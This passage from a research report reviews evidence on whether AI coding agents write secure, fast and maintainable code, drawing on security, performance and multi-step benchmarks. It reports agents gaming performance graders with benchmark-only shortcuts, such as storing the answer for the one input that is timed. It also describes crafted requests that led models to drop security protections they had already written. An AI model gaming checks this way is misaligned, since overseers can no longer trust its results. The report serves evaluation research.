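For three of the four models, this is a large gain with almost no downside. It is also much larger than the gain from naming the exact weakness in SusVibes, possibly because that experiment used an older model. Another possible reason is that the SusVibes prompts already included a general reminder, so naming the weakness could add only what the reminder had not achieved.

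The added sentence contains no technical information, yet GPT-5.6 Sol nearly doubled its joint rate with it. The model must already have been able to write many of the defences it had left out. Wu and colleagues take the remaining failures as a sign that the models lack knowledge of secure programming, but the improvement suggests that missing knowledge was not the problem in many of the tasks.

Models' answers to direct questions about security support this reading. In *SoK*, Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026) turned 456 published rules for secure programming into 6,382 questions with fixed answers, then compared models' scores with the code those models wrote. The models scored far above chance. Those with higher scores also wrote better code, but all of them applied the rules less reliably than they answered questions about them. Some programs contained a recommended defence but remained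 open to attack, because a general rule such as "validate the input" does not specify which inputs are dangerous to a particular piece of code.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen and GLM, the added sentence brought the joint rate to about 50% for memory safety, file paths and deserialization. Server-side request forgery and information exposure still had some of the lowest rates. To write secure code, an agent still has to find out which files the server may open and who will read the output. Wu and colleagues did not test a prompt that stated the missing policy, such as "open only files in the models folder".

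## Whether newer models, instructions and training make the code safer

Newer models write safer code. In October 2026, Santos de Moura and colleagues compared successive models from seven families. In every family, the newest large model produced code that both worked and withstood attack more often than the oldest one, but none of the newest models did so reliably.

The experiment tested 32 models on the 119 CWEval tasks, using prompts that describe a function without mentioning security. Each model answered each task 100 times, for a total of 380,800 programs. Every model family has three generations of large models, and some also have compact, cheaper ones. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the functionality-security gap between the oldest and newest large models.

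| Family | Oldest and newest large model | One attempt | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, GPT-5.6 Sol | −17.5 | −14.8 |
| DeepSeek | V3, V4 Pro | −9.4 | −16.0 |
| MiniMax | M2.1, M3 | −5.6 | −8.5 |
| Qwen | Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 | −5.0 | −3.3* |
| Z.ai | GLM 4.5, GLM 5.2 | −4.6 | −7.7 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2, Kimi K2.7 Code | −3.7 | no clear change |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.7* | −10.7 |

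*Small enough to be chance.

At 50 attempts, the gap is the share of tasks for which a model would write working code at least once but never secure code. The gap narrowed in every model family on at least one of these measures, but it didn't close in any of them. For the newest model in each family, the one-attempt gap ranged from 13 points for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table is a poor way to rank the families because OpenAI's three generations cover 26 months and MiniMax's cover less than six.

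The gap also understates Google's progress. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote working code in 69% of attempts and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 94%. The code was both working and secure in about 38% and 66% of attempts, respectively. The share of working code that was vulnerable fell from roughly 45% to 30%, but the gap barely changed because much more of the code worked. OpenAI's improvement came entirely between GPT-4o and GPT-5. GPT-5.6 Sol had a slightly wider gap than GPT-5, which was released eleven months earlier.

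An earlier experiment on the same tasks, *Smarter, but Not Safer* by Cannavale, Recupito and colleagues, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. It tested four versions each of GPT, Claude Sonnet and Llama, and found that GPT and Claude had improved only marginally and Llama not at all. Yet GPT's one-attempt gap in its data fell from 36.0 to 14.4 points, which seems more than marginal. The paper also suggested that open-weight models were stagnating, but Llama was the only open-weight family it tested, and all five open-weight families in the newer study improved.

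Santos de Moura and colleagues left out Claude because the earlier experiment had covered it, though only up to Sonnet 4.5. Al Mamun and Uddin (2026), in *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation*, ran the same CWEval tasks on Claude Sonnet 5.5. When the prompts didn't mention security, 84.7% of its programs worked and 81.2% both worked and were secure, a gap of 3.5 points. CWEval has been public since January 2025, so newer models may have trained on it, and its tasks are single functions. On the real projects in LSCBench, Claude Fable 5 had a gap of 66 points, so a small gap on CWEval is a poor guide to the security of a whole application.

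### Weaknesses that persist and weaknesses that return

Nearly every model in every generation failed to prevent two weaknesses: log injection, in which an attacker uses a line break to forge log entries, and HTTP response splitting, in which a line break in a value lets an attacker add lines to the header of the server's reply. Removing line breaks prevents both. In the response-splitting tasks, the models often checked the type of header carefully but then copied the value into it unchanged. GPT-5 secured more than half of its working answers to these tasks, but the newest OpenAI models lost part of that gain.

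Other weaknesses returned in newer models after earlier ones had largely eliminated them. Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost stopped writing code that passes users' text to functions such as `eval`, the flaw in the shop's price calculator, but Gemini 3.1 Pro started doing it again. Out-of-bounds reads, in which a program reads past the end of its data, rose from zero in GPT-4o's code to a measurable rate in code from OpenAI's newest models.

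One security regression came from a more ambitious design for text search. Code from older models searched for the exact words, while code from the newest large Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek models treated the search text as a regular expression, which describes a pattern to match. Certain patterns take extremely long to match against certain texts, so a user who supplies both can tie up the server. The newer code still passes the same functional tests as the older code.

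These findings about single weaknesses are less certain than the overall trend, because several of CWEval's 31 weakness types have only one or two tasks. But the average can improve while a particular protection disappears. At 50 attempts, Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot all had a wider gap in their middle generation than in their first, so upgrading from the first to the middle generation could have made the code less secure.

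Compact models were usually not measurably worse than large ones. Of 22 comparisons within a family and generation, 13 showed no clear difference, and the compact model had the wider gap in eight of the other nine. GPT-5.6 Luna's one-attempt gap was 6.3 points wider than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and Luna's code was less secure than the older GPT-5 mini's on most of the 16 worst weaknesses. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote working code almost as often as V4 Pro, but less of it was secure, which a user who checked only whether the code worked would not have noticed. The exception was Gemini 3.7 Flash, which had a narrower gap than Gemini 3.1 Pro but is also six months newer.

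### Why Veracode's average barely moves

Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) seems to contradict all this. It gives an average security pass rate of 56% for 11 models tested in summer 2026, compared with 55% in the first report of the series. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) also put the figure at 55%. The two experiments differ in almost every respect:

| | Santos de Moura and colleagues | Veracode |
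|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 119 functions with 31 types of weakness | 80 functions with 4 types of weakness |
| Languages | C, C++, Go, JavaScript, Python | Java, JavaScript, C#, Python |
| Check that the code works | Functional tests | Whether it compiles |
| Check that it is secure | An attack on the running code | Veracode's own static scanner |
| What the trend compares | Generations of the same family | The average of whichever models it tested |

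The choice of tasks probably explains most of the difference. A quarter of Veracode's tasks test for SQL injection and another quarter for weak encryption. Models passed these 83% and 87% of the time on average. The other half test for cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's text runs as code in another user's browser, and log injection. Models passed these 15% and 12% of the time. A model that passed every SQL injection and encryption task and failed the rest would score 50%, and six of the 11 summer models scored between 50% and 53%. Progress on the other weaknesses that CWEval tests would not change a model's Veracode score.

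In both experiments, models had hardly improved at avoiding log injection. The results differ on cross-site scripting, which OpenAI's newest large model avoided in every working CWEval answer, while Veracode found only a modest improvement on a closely related weakness. Grading may explain part of the difference. A function that displays text is dangerous only if the text can come from an attacker and nothing has cleaned it first, and Veracode's prompt contains only one function, which may not show whether those conditions hold. Veracode says models will keep failing such tasks until they can trace data across files, which it calls an architectural limitation. That conclusion goes too far, because the models in the experiment had no other files to read, whereas a coding agent can open them.

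Veracode did not test whether the code works, so a program that omits the risky operation would pass. The company checked a small sample by hand and found such omissions extremely rare. It also sells the scanner that graded the code. Its scores are useful evidence on four common weaknesses, but they do not show that the security of generated code in general has stayed the same.

A second static study also lacked functional tests, and its rankings are odd. *The Security Gap in AI-Generated Code* (Flood, 2026) describes an experiment in which the security consultancy IOActive tested 27 models or applications with 730 requests. StarCoder2, a small older model, scored 62.8%, ahead of GPT-5.4 (59.5%) and Claude Opus 4.6 (55.9%). GPT-3.5 Turbo also scored higher than Opus. These older models are unlikely to write safer programs that do the same job. Their programs may be simpler or incomplete,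 which would leave the detectors less to flag.

The coding application made a larger difference than the model in this study. GPT-5.4 scored 78.7% in the Codex application, 19 points more than when queried directly. With a set of security instructions added, it scored 83.8%. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 7.5 points in Claude Code. Small differences in the study mean little, because the report gives its overall average as 58.1%, 58.9% and 59.8% in different places.

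### Asking for secure code

A general request for security can help a lot, as one added sentence did in LSCBench, but the effect depends on the model. Flood tested nine models with increasingly detailed instructions. Adding only "write secure code" raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 55.9% to 61.7% and lowered CodeLlama's from 60.3% to 53.9%. Five of the nine models scored worst with this instruction, out of the six prompt versions. Examples of secure and insecure code worked better, though three of the older local models did best with no security instruction. These scores come from the same static detectors, so they don't show whether the code still worked.

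Al Mamun and Uddin ran Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 on 48 CWEval tasks, five times each. When the prompt asked the agent to check that its code worked, 94.2% of the programs worked, and 86.7% both worked and were secure. When the prompt asked for code that was both functional and secure, those rates were 88.8% and 87.9%. Out of 240 runs, the security prompt produced three more programs that both worked and were secure, but 13 fewer that worked. LSCBench's sentence had produced much larger gains, but the agents there started with a joint rate of about 20%, which left more room for improvement.

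Retrieval can provide more specific help. A program searches a collection of documents and adds the relevant ones to the prompt. Al Mamun and Uddin compared several methods on all 119 tasks, and each model wrote five programs per task with each method. The figures are percentages of all those programs, averaged for the four open models.

| What the model received | Open models: worked | Open models: worked and secure | Sonnet 5.5: worked | Sonnet 5.5: worked and secure |
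|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 73.0 | 51.7 | 84.7 | 81.2 |
| Security instruction and five descriptions of weaknesses | 69.5 | 61.9 | 89.6 | 86.6 |
| Examples of vulnerable and repaired code | 60.1 | 51.9 | 72.8 | 69.6 |
| Comments from a second, reviewing agent | 79.1 | 59.1 | 89.9 | 87.9 |
| SecGent, the researchers' own method | 79.6 | 71.6 | 92.8 | 92.1 |

Examples of vulnerable and repaired code made the open models' programs more resistant to attack, but broke so many of them that the joint rate stayed the same. A task about HTTP headers shows how this happens. The function had to store a visitor's preferred languages, and the secure solution was to reject line breaks. With descriptions of weaknesses in the prompt, Qwen3-Coder-30B also rejected any list of more than one language. This blocked the attack, but it would also reject a request from an ordinary browser that asked for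 American English first and any other English second. Four of the model's five answers had this fault.

SecGent tries to avoid it in two ways. The first is a better search. A task description covers what the code should do and seldom contains words like "injection", so searching with it found the right weakness among the top five results for only 47.1% of tasks. SecGent has an LLM describe a hypothetical insecure version of the program, then uses that description to search a rewritten catalogue of weaknesses. After the same LLM reordered the results, the right weakness was in the top five for 89.1% of tasks.

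The other safeguard is a pair of tests, one functional and one for security, which an LLM writes before any code exists. If the code fails, the model proposes a repair, and SecGent keeps it only if one test result improves and neither gets worse. Across five models, the repairs turned 71 failing programs into working, secure ones and spoiled 11 good ones, usually because a generated test was wrong. Of the 71, 66 had not worked before the repair, so the repairs mainly fixed code that didn't work rather than working code that was insecure. Most of Sonnet 5.5's improvement also came from getting more programs to work. Its functional pass rate rose by 8.1 points, while the gap between the share of its programs that worked and the share that were also secure could shrink by at most 3.5 points.

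### Surroundings and ordinary requests

Existing code also affects how secure an agent's code is. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) found that agents wrote more secure code when the neighbouring code already defended against the relevant attack, but that they also reproduced weaknesses in that code. Instructing them to follow the project's conventions made the effect stronger. CWEval's Python tasks on YAML files had a similar result. The prompt imports the library's unsafe loader, and about four in five working answers used it and were vulnerable. The rest used the safe loader and were all secure. In JavaScript, where the loader is safe by default, no working answer was vulnerable.

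A harmless-looking request can also make a model leave out a protection it would otherwise have included. In *Usability as a Weapon*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) took tasks that four models had solved securely and added a requirement that a customer or manager might make. Requests for simpler or faster code, which did not ask for weaker security, made 56% to 61% of the secure solutions vulnerable. Requests for an extra feature that could have been added securely made 82% to 86% vulnerable.

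These are worst-case rates, because an LLM designed each request to lead the model to a known insecure shortcut and had up to three rounds to find a request that worked. For extra features, the success rate was 51.3% in the first round and 83.6% after all three. An ordinary user who asks for simple code will do much less damage on average. Still, the models had just written the secure version, and they dropped it without being told to.

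### Training an agent to look for risks

If agents leave out defences they can write, training might make them include those defences unprompted. Earlier attempts had mixed results. *CWEval* (2025) found that a model retrained with the SafeCoder method wrote code that was both working and secure much less often than the original model did. Dai, Xu and Tao (2026) point out that most evaluations of such methods measure security and function on separate datasets, so they can miss this kind of loss.

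Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecureVibe*, began by studying what secure and insecure attempts did differently. They compared GPT-5.6 Sol with the smaller Qwen 3.5 35B on SusVibes, the benchmark of features that people had once written insecurely, and looked only at code that worked. An LLM labelled three kinds of behaviour in each run:

- **Planning:** the agent identified a risk and decided what to do about it.
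- **Coding:** it added a protection.
- **Testing:** it checked a security property, for example by trying an attack.

The less secure agent was less than half as likely to plan and test effectively for the hidden risk. Within GPT-5.6 Sol's own runs, working on the right risk also correlated with passing the security tests (0.47 for coding, 0.29 for planning and 0.20 for testing). But when the researchers counted every security measure, relevant or not, the correlations were negative for coding (−0.12) and testing (−0.19). An agent may therefore add many security checks and still miss the one that matters. The correlations don't prove that planning causes secure code, since easier tasks could lead to both. The 0.47 correlation for coding is also partly circular, because the security tests mostly check whether the agent added the right protection.

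SecureVibe trains Qwen 3.5 35B in two stages. In the first, the model imitates 1,648 successful examples from a larger model. Most are ordinary or security-focused coding runs, but in 95 the larger model identifies the risks in a feature request, and in 110 it writes a test that distinguishes a vulnerable version of the code from a secure one.

In the second stage, the model attempts coding tasks itself and receives a reward for each result:

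| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| No code change submitted | −1 |
| A change that cannot be applied to the project | −0.75 |
| Code that fails the functional tests | −0.5 |
| Code that works but is insecure | 0.5 |
| Code that works and is secure | 1 |

The model makes several attempts at each task, and the training compares them with one another:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

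A positive advantage makes the choices in that attempt more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely. Suppose four attempts earn 1, 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5. The average is 0.375, so training slightly encourages the two insecure programs, which earn 0.5 each because they work. If the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0.5, the average is 0.875, and training discourages the insecure program. If all four programs work but are insecure, they earn the same reward and training discards the group. The model therefore learns little about security from tasks where it never finds a secure solution.

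A second version adds hints to deal with such tasks. One copy of the model attempts the task as usual. Another copy sees the same attempt and a hint describing the danger, and training moves the first copy's choice of each token towards the second's. The hints are used only during training. Naming only the type of weakness barely helped, so the hints include concrete attack inputs and the correct response to them.

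On BaxBench, SecureVibe raised the joint pass rate by 6.9 points. On the 78 SusVibes tasks with weakness types absent from the training data, the version with hints raised it from 7.7% to 19.2%, or from 6 tasks to 15. The number of these tasks with working code rose more, from 16 to 30. The secure share of working code rose from 38% to 50%, but the number of working, vulnerable solutions also rose, from 10 to 15. Much of the benefit came from the model becoming better at programming in general, and its score on SWE-bench Verified also rose by up to 4.1 points.

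The training worked better for small new back ends than for features in existing projects. On held-out tasks of the kinds used in training, the joint rate rose from 18.5% to 33.9% at best for the new back ends, but only from 13.3% to 15.3% for the features. Wang and colleagues trained one fairly small model, so the results don't show how much the method would help a model such as GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Why skill at attack does not make code secure

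The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra can break into hardened test networks without help. None of the experiments above tested code written by these two models, and it may well be safer than their predecessors' code. But a model that is good at attacking systems can still write insecure code, for several reasons.

An agent that is trying to break into a system has an explicit goal and gets feedback on whether each attempt succeeds. It can fail many times because it needs only one way in. When the same agent adds a button for cancelling an order, its goal is a working button. The tests pass even if a stranger can cancel the order, so nothing prompts the agent to look for flaws it could find as an attacker. To secure the code, it would have to look for those flaws without being asked and close every way in.

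The effects of different prompts help show whether a model lacks knowledge or doesn't apply it. GPT-5.6 Sol's large improvement after LSCBench's reminder and the protections that models dropped in *Usability as a Weapon* both suggest that the models had the knowledge but didn't apply it. Missing knowledge is a more likely explanation for some weaker models, such as CodeLlama, which did worse with every version of Flood's security instructions.

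An intermediate possibility is that a model knows a weakness in general but fails to recognise it in the code it is writing. Wang and colleagues favour this explanation because showing their model concrete attacks helped, while naming the type of weakness hardly did. But a hint that contains the attack input and the correct response also supplies part of the answer, which weakens their evidence.

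Some of the missing information is about the business rather than security, such as whether the shop's packers may see customers' phone numbers. Skill at attacking software does not provide that information.

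## Speed and cost under heavy use

The code also does not show how many orders the crockery shop will have in two years. If the agent writes for a few dozen orders, the result can be correct, secure and fast when the owner tries it, but too slow to use once the shop has many more.

Suppose the owner asks for a page that lists the latest 200 orders with each customer's name, and the agent writes this:

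```
orders = database.query(
    "SELECT * FROM orders ORDER BY placed_at DESC LIMIT 200")
for order in orders:
    order.customer = database.query(
        "SELECT * FROM customers WHERE id = ?", order.customer_id)
```

The first query fetches the orders, and the loop then runs one more query for each order, which makes 201. If a query takes 5 milliseconds, mostly for the trip to the database and back, the page needs about one second. A join fetches the same information in one query, which may take only a few milliseconds:

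```
SELECT orders.*, customers.name
FROM orders JOIN customers ON customers.id = orders.customer_id
ORDER BY orders.placed_at DESC LIMIT 200;
```

A test with three orders does not reveal the problem, because the slow version runs four queries in 20 milliseconds and the fast one takes about 5, a difference no person would notice. A functional test compares only the names on the page, which are the same in both versions. Even a test with 200 orders may miss the problem if the database runs on the programmer's computer, where each query might take 0.2 milliseconds and all 201 would finish in about 40 milliseconds.

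Programmers call this the N+1 query problem. *Querying Graph-Relational Data* (2025) notes that its effect often goes unnoticed until a system holds a lot of data. With an ORM, just reading `order.customer.name` can run one of the extra queries.

### Other ways to slow down or stop

With repeated queries, twice as many orders take twice as long. Some code gets worse much faster than that. Before a mailing, the shop might remove duplicate email addresses like this:

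```
unique = []
for address in addresses:
    if address not in unique:
        unique.append(address)
```

The third line compares each address with those already on the list, one after another. If all *n* addresses differ, it makes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons, so the work grows roughly with the square of the number of addresses.

| Addresses | Comparisons | Time at 20 million comparisons a second |
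|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,950 | Under a millisecond |
| 10,000 | About 50 million | 2.5 seconds |
| 1,000,000 | About 500 billion | About 7 hours |

Renting a server twice as fast would let the shop process only about 41% more addresses in the same time. Replacing the list with a set, a structure that finds an item without checking all the others, cuts the work to about one lookup per address.

A missing database index causes a similarly unexpected slowdown. An index is a sorted record of where each value occurs, which lets the database find a customer's orders in a few steps instead of reading the whole table. PostgreSQL automatically creates an index for a table's main identifier but not for a column such as `customer_id` in the orders table, so somebody has to add it. The database must update each index whenever the data changes, so indexing every column is not a good solution.

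Code can also run out of memory. A spreadsheet export that loads every order before writing the file needs about 4 gigabytes for two million orders of 2 kilobytes each. On a server with 2 gigabytes, the program crashes, and the checkout may crash with it. Loading and writing a thousand orders at a time avoids this.

Finally, a back end usually shares a fixed number of database connections among its visitors. With 20 connections and an orders page that holds one for a second, the shop can serve 20 page views a second. If a sale brings 30 a second, the queue grows by ten every second. After a minute 600 people are waiting, and a new arrival waits half a minute. With the joined query at 5 milliseconds, the same 20 connections could in principle serve 4,000 page views a second. The owner could pay for a larger database instead of fixing the query, but would then pay for it every month. (Heavy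 traffic also gives race conditions more chances to occur.)

### Speeding up real projects

Three benchmarks test whether agents can make existing open-source projects faster: *GSO* (2025), with 102 tasks, *SWE-Perf* (2025), with 140, and *SWE-fficiency* (2025), with 498. Each task starts from a project as it was before a human programmer sped it up. The agent edits the code, and the grader checks that it still works and times it. The human's version sets the target. *PerfAgent* (2026), which describes an agent built for such work, gives the usual measure:

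speedup ratio = agent's speedup / human's speedup

If the original program takes 12 seconds, the human's version takes 4 and the agent's takes 6, the human's speedup is 3, the agent's is 2, and the ratio of the agent's speedup to the human's is 0.67.

*Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) audited all three benchmarks and collected the public scores up to 30 April 2026. All the models in the table ran in the OpenHands harness.

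| Model | GSO: tasks at human speed or better | SWE-fficiency: official score | SWE-fficiency: median speedup ratio | SWE-fficiency: tasks faster than the human's version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.2% | 0.155 | 1.006 | 258 of 498 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.5% | 0.148 | 1.004 | 259 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.5% | 0.225 | 0.986 | 212 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.6% | 0.102 | 0.993 | 235 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.7% | 0.116 | 0.858 | 164 |
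| GPT-5 | 6.9% | 0.157 | 0.950 | 228 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.9% | 0.031 | 0.497 | 38 |

A few very bad results can greatly lower a model's official SWE-fficiency score, because the benchmark combines its tasks with a harmonic mean. A score of 1 means matching the human speedup. Opus 4.6 scored only 0.155, even though it matched the human on the median task and was faster on more than half. If an agent matched the human on 497 tasks and had the lowest possible ratio, 0.001, on the last one, its score would be 498 / (497 + 1,000), or 0.33. Chen and colleagues found that the ten worst tasks carried between 58.5% and 82.8% of the weight in each model's score.

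A very low ratio often means that the agent missed a large speedup. The benchmark treats a broken patch as if the agent had changed nothing, so if the human made a program 500 times faster and the agent's patch failed, the ratio is 0.002. Readers who care about such cases have reason to weight them heavily, but the median and the count in the last column are more informative for comparing models.

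The human patches are also an unreliable target. Chen and colleagues reran all 740 on four types of cloud machine, three times on each. Only 39 of GSO's patches, 11 of SWE-Perf's and 411 of SWE-fficiency's met their benchmark's standard for a real improvement every time. In SWE-Perf, the median human patch changed the running time by 0.03%, far too little to distinguish a good agent from a bad one.

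At least one of ten public submissions matched or beat the human solution on 384 of the 450 sound tasks in GSO and SWE-fficiency. Picking the best of ten answers is more realistic here than it was for security, because developers can time each version and use tests to rule out broken ones. On 65 of the other 66 tasks, the best submission still ran faster than the original code, typically achieving 85% to 88% of the human speedup. About half of these submissions used the same general kind of optimization as the human. Chen and colleagues suggest that the agents had found a useful idea but stopped before fully working it out.

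These scores predate Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6, and newer models would probably do better. The human patches are also public, so memorization could raise the scores, as OpenAI found on SWE-bench.

*PERFOPT-Bench* (2026), a successor from July, gives agents correct but deliberately slow programs to speed up, then runs hidden tests and audits how each agent got its result. Some of the largest speedups came from shortcuts that worked only on the benchmark. An agent could, for instance, store the answer for the one input that the grader times. No combination of model and harness was best on every kind of program, and changing the harness could substantially change a model's results.

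### Fast code that nobody requested

In all of these experiments, the agent is told that the code is slow and asked to make it faster. Chen and colleagues add that the benchmarks often show the agent which code to improve or which workload to run. The shop's owner asks for a list of orders without mentioning speed.

Models can fix repeated queries when they know that speed is the goal. *ProcArena* (2026) tested seven models on database procedures that researchers had deliberately slowed down. Some changes replaced a join with an N+1 lookup, as on the shop's orders page, and others replaced a single update of many rows with a loop that updated one row at a time. The researchers told the models that each procedure was correct but slow, without saying where the problem was. Across 240 tasks, most of the models' versions ran at least as fast as the original procedure.

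How often agents write such code is much less certain. Older benchmarks such as EffiBench and Mercury measure the efficiency of generated code, but on short, self-contained problems with no database and no other users. Newer models tend to treat search text as a pattern, which can tie up a server. This shows that a stronger model may choose a slower design without being asked to, but it is only one example. None of this evidence shows how often a current agent, asked only for a list of orders, produces a page with 201 queries.

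As with security and crash safety, one sentence about speed in the prompt might help a lot, since models can fix N+1 lookups when told to look for something slow. Efficiency may also be less of a problem than security, because joins are common in ordinary code and therefore in the models' training data.

### Whether a measurable target explains the difference

Agents can write fast code, and the best evidence that they can compete with skilled people at it comes from METR. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimization tasks.

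Newer models also help the people who work with them. In METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6 and spent eight hours speeding up a model-training script. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level the others reached in eight. Every participant had an AI model, so the pilot does not measure what people could do without one.

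Running time is an unusually good target for an agent, because the agent can change the code, time it, keep the change if the code runs faster, and try again. Even weak models can get far this way, as an early METR experiment showed. Most of the agents' solutions were no better than the starting code, but the agents submitted them more than ten times as fast as the human experts did. On one task, speeding up a kernel (a small program for a graphics chip), both o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat all nine experts. The experts gained more from extra time, and with eight hours they overtook the best agents on the tasks as a whole.

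Training probably matters as well. Epoch AI notes that tasks with checkable answers are natural targets for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and is rewarded for good results, and that progress may have been slower where correctness is harder to verify. METR's results fit this. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR also asked models to design AI evaluations for use in its own research, and that staff judged none of them good enough. METR's page about earlier tasks, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports that agents' results drop substantially when METR scores them as a whole instead of by an automatic rule.

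Speed alone can be the wrong target. In *ProcArena*, procedures written by two models achieved their speed by doing far more database work than the originals, in some cases hundreds of times as much. Such a procedure looks fine when it runs alone but can slow everything else down when hundreds of customers are using the database.

A model can miss the bottleneck even when it is given performance figures. In *Evaluating the Practical Effectiveness of LLM-Driven Index Tuning on Microsoft SQL Server* (2026), a model had to recommend indexes for a company workload. When it was given one query at a time, the best combination of its recommendations improved the whole workload by more than 80%, about as much as SQL Server's own tuning tool. When it was given many queries together, its recommendations barely helped, although the prompt listed each query's estimated cost. The model looked for patterns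 across the queries and overlooked the few that took most of the time.

A measurable target thus plausibly explains much of the difference between METR's results and slow pages in real applications, but it isn't the only possible explanation. An agent in an optimization test also knows that speed matters, which might be enough without any measurement. The human comparison matters too, because METR's testers on its earlier tasks were professionals with about five years' experience but were new to the code, and a company's own database specialist would be harder to beat. To separate these explanations, researchers could give agents the same feature request in three forms: as the owner would write it, with a sentence saying that the shop will have two million orders, and with a speed test that the agent can run.

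### Few tests under load

A load test checks whether a service can handle heavy use by sending it the traffic of many users at once and recording how response times and errors change as the number of users rises. Very few published load tests cover agent-built services. BackendForge, ABC-Bench and Vibe Code Bench test whether the finished application works correctly but not how many users it can serve, so a high score on any of them is no evidence of how the application would perform under heavy traffic.

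It is hard to decide what counts as a pass, because people who ask for an online shop seldom say how many visitors to expect. Von Arx and colleagues left out resource-exhaustion attacks for a similar reason. The test database also has to be large, because a thousand simulated visitors to a shop with three orders would use up its connections but would not reveal the missing index. An average response time can hide a problem that many customers notice. If loading a page takes 20 separate requests and each has a 1% chance of being very slow, about 18% of page views will include at least one slow request.

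The closest evidence from a heavily used service is about finding slowdowns after release. In November 2026, OpenAI described its Performance Factory, in which Codex agents look for the causes of slowdowns in ChatGPT. *OpenAI Built a 'Performance Factory' Where Codex Agents Fix ChatGPT Slowdowns* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the agents had investigated 1,700 cases and found 600 root causes. In the first version of the process, an alert about response times or availability starts the investigation, an agent proposes a fix, and an engineer reviews it. After the fix is released, another agent checks whether performance has returned to normal.

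According to Faisal, OpenAI built this system because the pace of development with agents had made its older way of working "unsustainable". That may mean that agents write slower code, or only that they write much more of it. The agents have over 30 specialised tools built by OpenAI's performance team, and ChatGPT has enough users for a small slowdown to show up clearly in the measurements. A new shop has neither the tools nor the users, and may not learn how its code performs under heavy load until it holds its first sale.

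## Large codebases and repeated changes

The crockery shop's code will also have to change many times after the shop makes its first sale. Adding the cancel button took one new API request and a few lines on the order page, but if the owner asks for gift cards a year later, the agent will have to change code that other parts of the shop already use.

Suppose the agent changes the `refund` function so that money spent from a gift card goes back to the gift card. The function used to return one amount and now returns two. In a larger program, there are more ways to get this wrong:

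- **Finding the code:** a search for "refund" misses an older file that uses the name `reverse_charge` for the same job.
- **Conventions:** if the shop stores every sum in cents, a new column in dollars causes no trouble until somebody adds the two together.
- **Hidden dependencies:** the monthly tax report may read the refunds table directly, without ever calling the changed function.
- **Callers elsewhere:** the staff's returns page and a nightly job both call `refund` and expect a single amount.

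The cancel button can pass its test with all four mistakes in place, and the owner may not notice the wrong tax report until the end of the month.

Repository size, change size and the number of earlier changes each make a task harder in a different way. A one-line fix in a million-line project is mostly a search problem, while a new 5,000-line program has no existing code to search but needs a lot of planning. Success on the tenth small request depends partly on whether the code can still be changed easily after the first nine. The effect of repository size alone has the least evidence, because tasks in larger projects usually need larger changes too. Larger changes do fail more often. On LSCBench, every model completed fewer tasks when it had to write more of the project.

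### Extending its own code

Most benchmarks start an agent from code that people wrote, so it never has to build on its own earlier choices. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) makes agents extend their own code. It has 36 problems, each divided into three to eight checkpoints (196 in total). At each checkpoint, the agent gets a new specification and the files it left at the previous one, but no record of the earlier conversation. The agent never sees the tests, and the specification describes only the program's external behavior, so the agent chooses the internal structure.

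In one problem, the agent builds a tool for searching source code. At the first checkpoint, the tool handles only Python files. The second adds JavaScript and C++, the third adds searching by code structure instead of text, the fourth adds automatic fixes, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that writes Python's rules into every part of the program at the start will have to rewrite much of it at the second checkpoint and again at the fifth.

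The benchmark reports three solve rates, each a percentage of the 196 checkpoints:

- **Core:** the program passes the tests of behaviour that the current specification states or shows in an example.
- **Isolated:** it passes every test for the current checkpoint, including tests of error handling and unusual cases.
- **Strict:** it passes all of those and every test from the earlier checkpoints.

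Orlanski, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, leads the benchmark, with funding from two US government agencies and Snorkel AI, the data company behind Senior SWE-Bench. The results below come from Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard as of November 2026. Erosion and verbosity measure code quality, and lower scores are better.

| Model and effort | Strict | Isolated | Core | Cost per checkpoint | Erosion | Verbosity |
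|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3 | 31.6 | 69.4 | $3.87 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 14.8 | 29.1 | 66.3 | $1.33 | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 14.8 | 28.1 | 66.8 | $1.51 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 14.3 | 32.1 | 70.9 | $3.84 | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3 | 29.6 | 74.0 | $0.99 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3 | 27.6 | 72.4 | $7.91 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
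| Claude Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8 | 27.6 | 71.9 | $4.17 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

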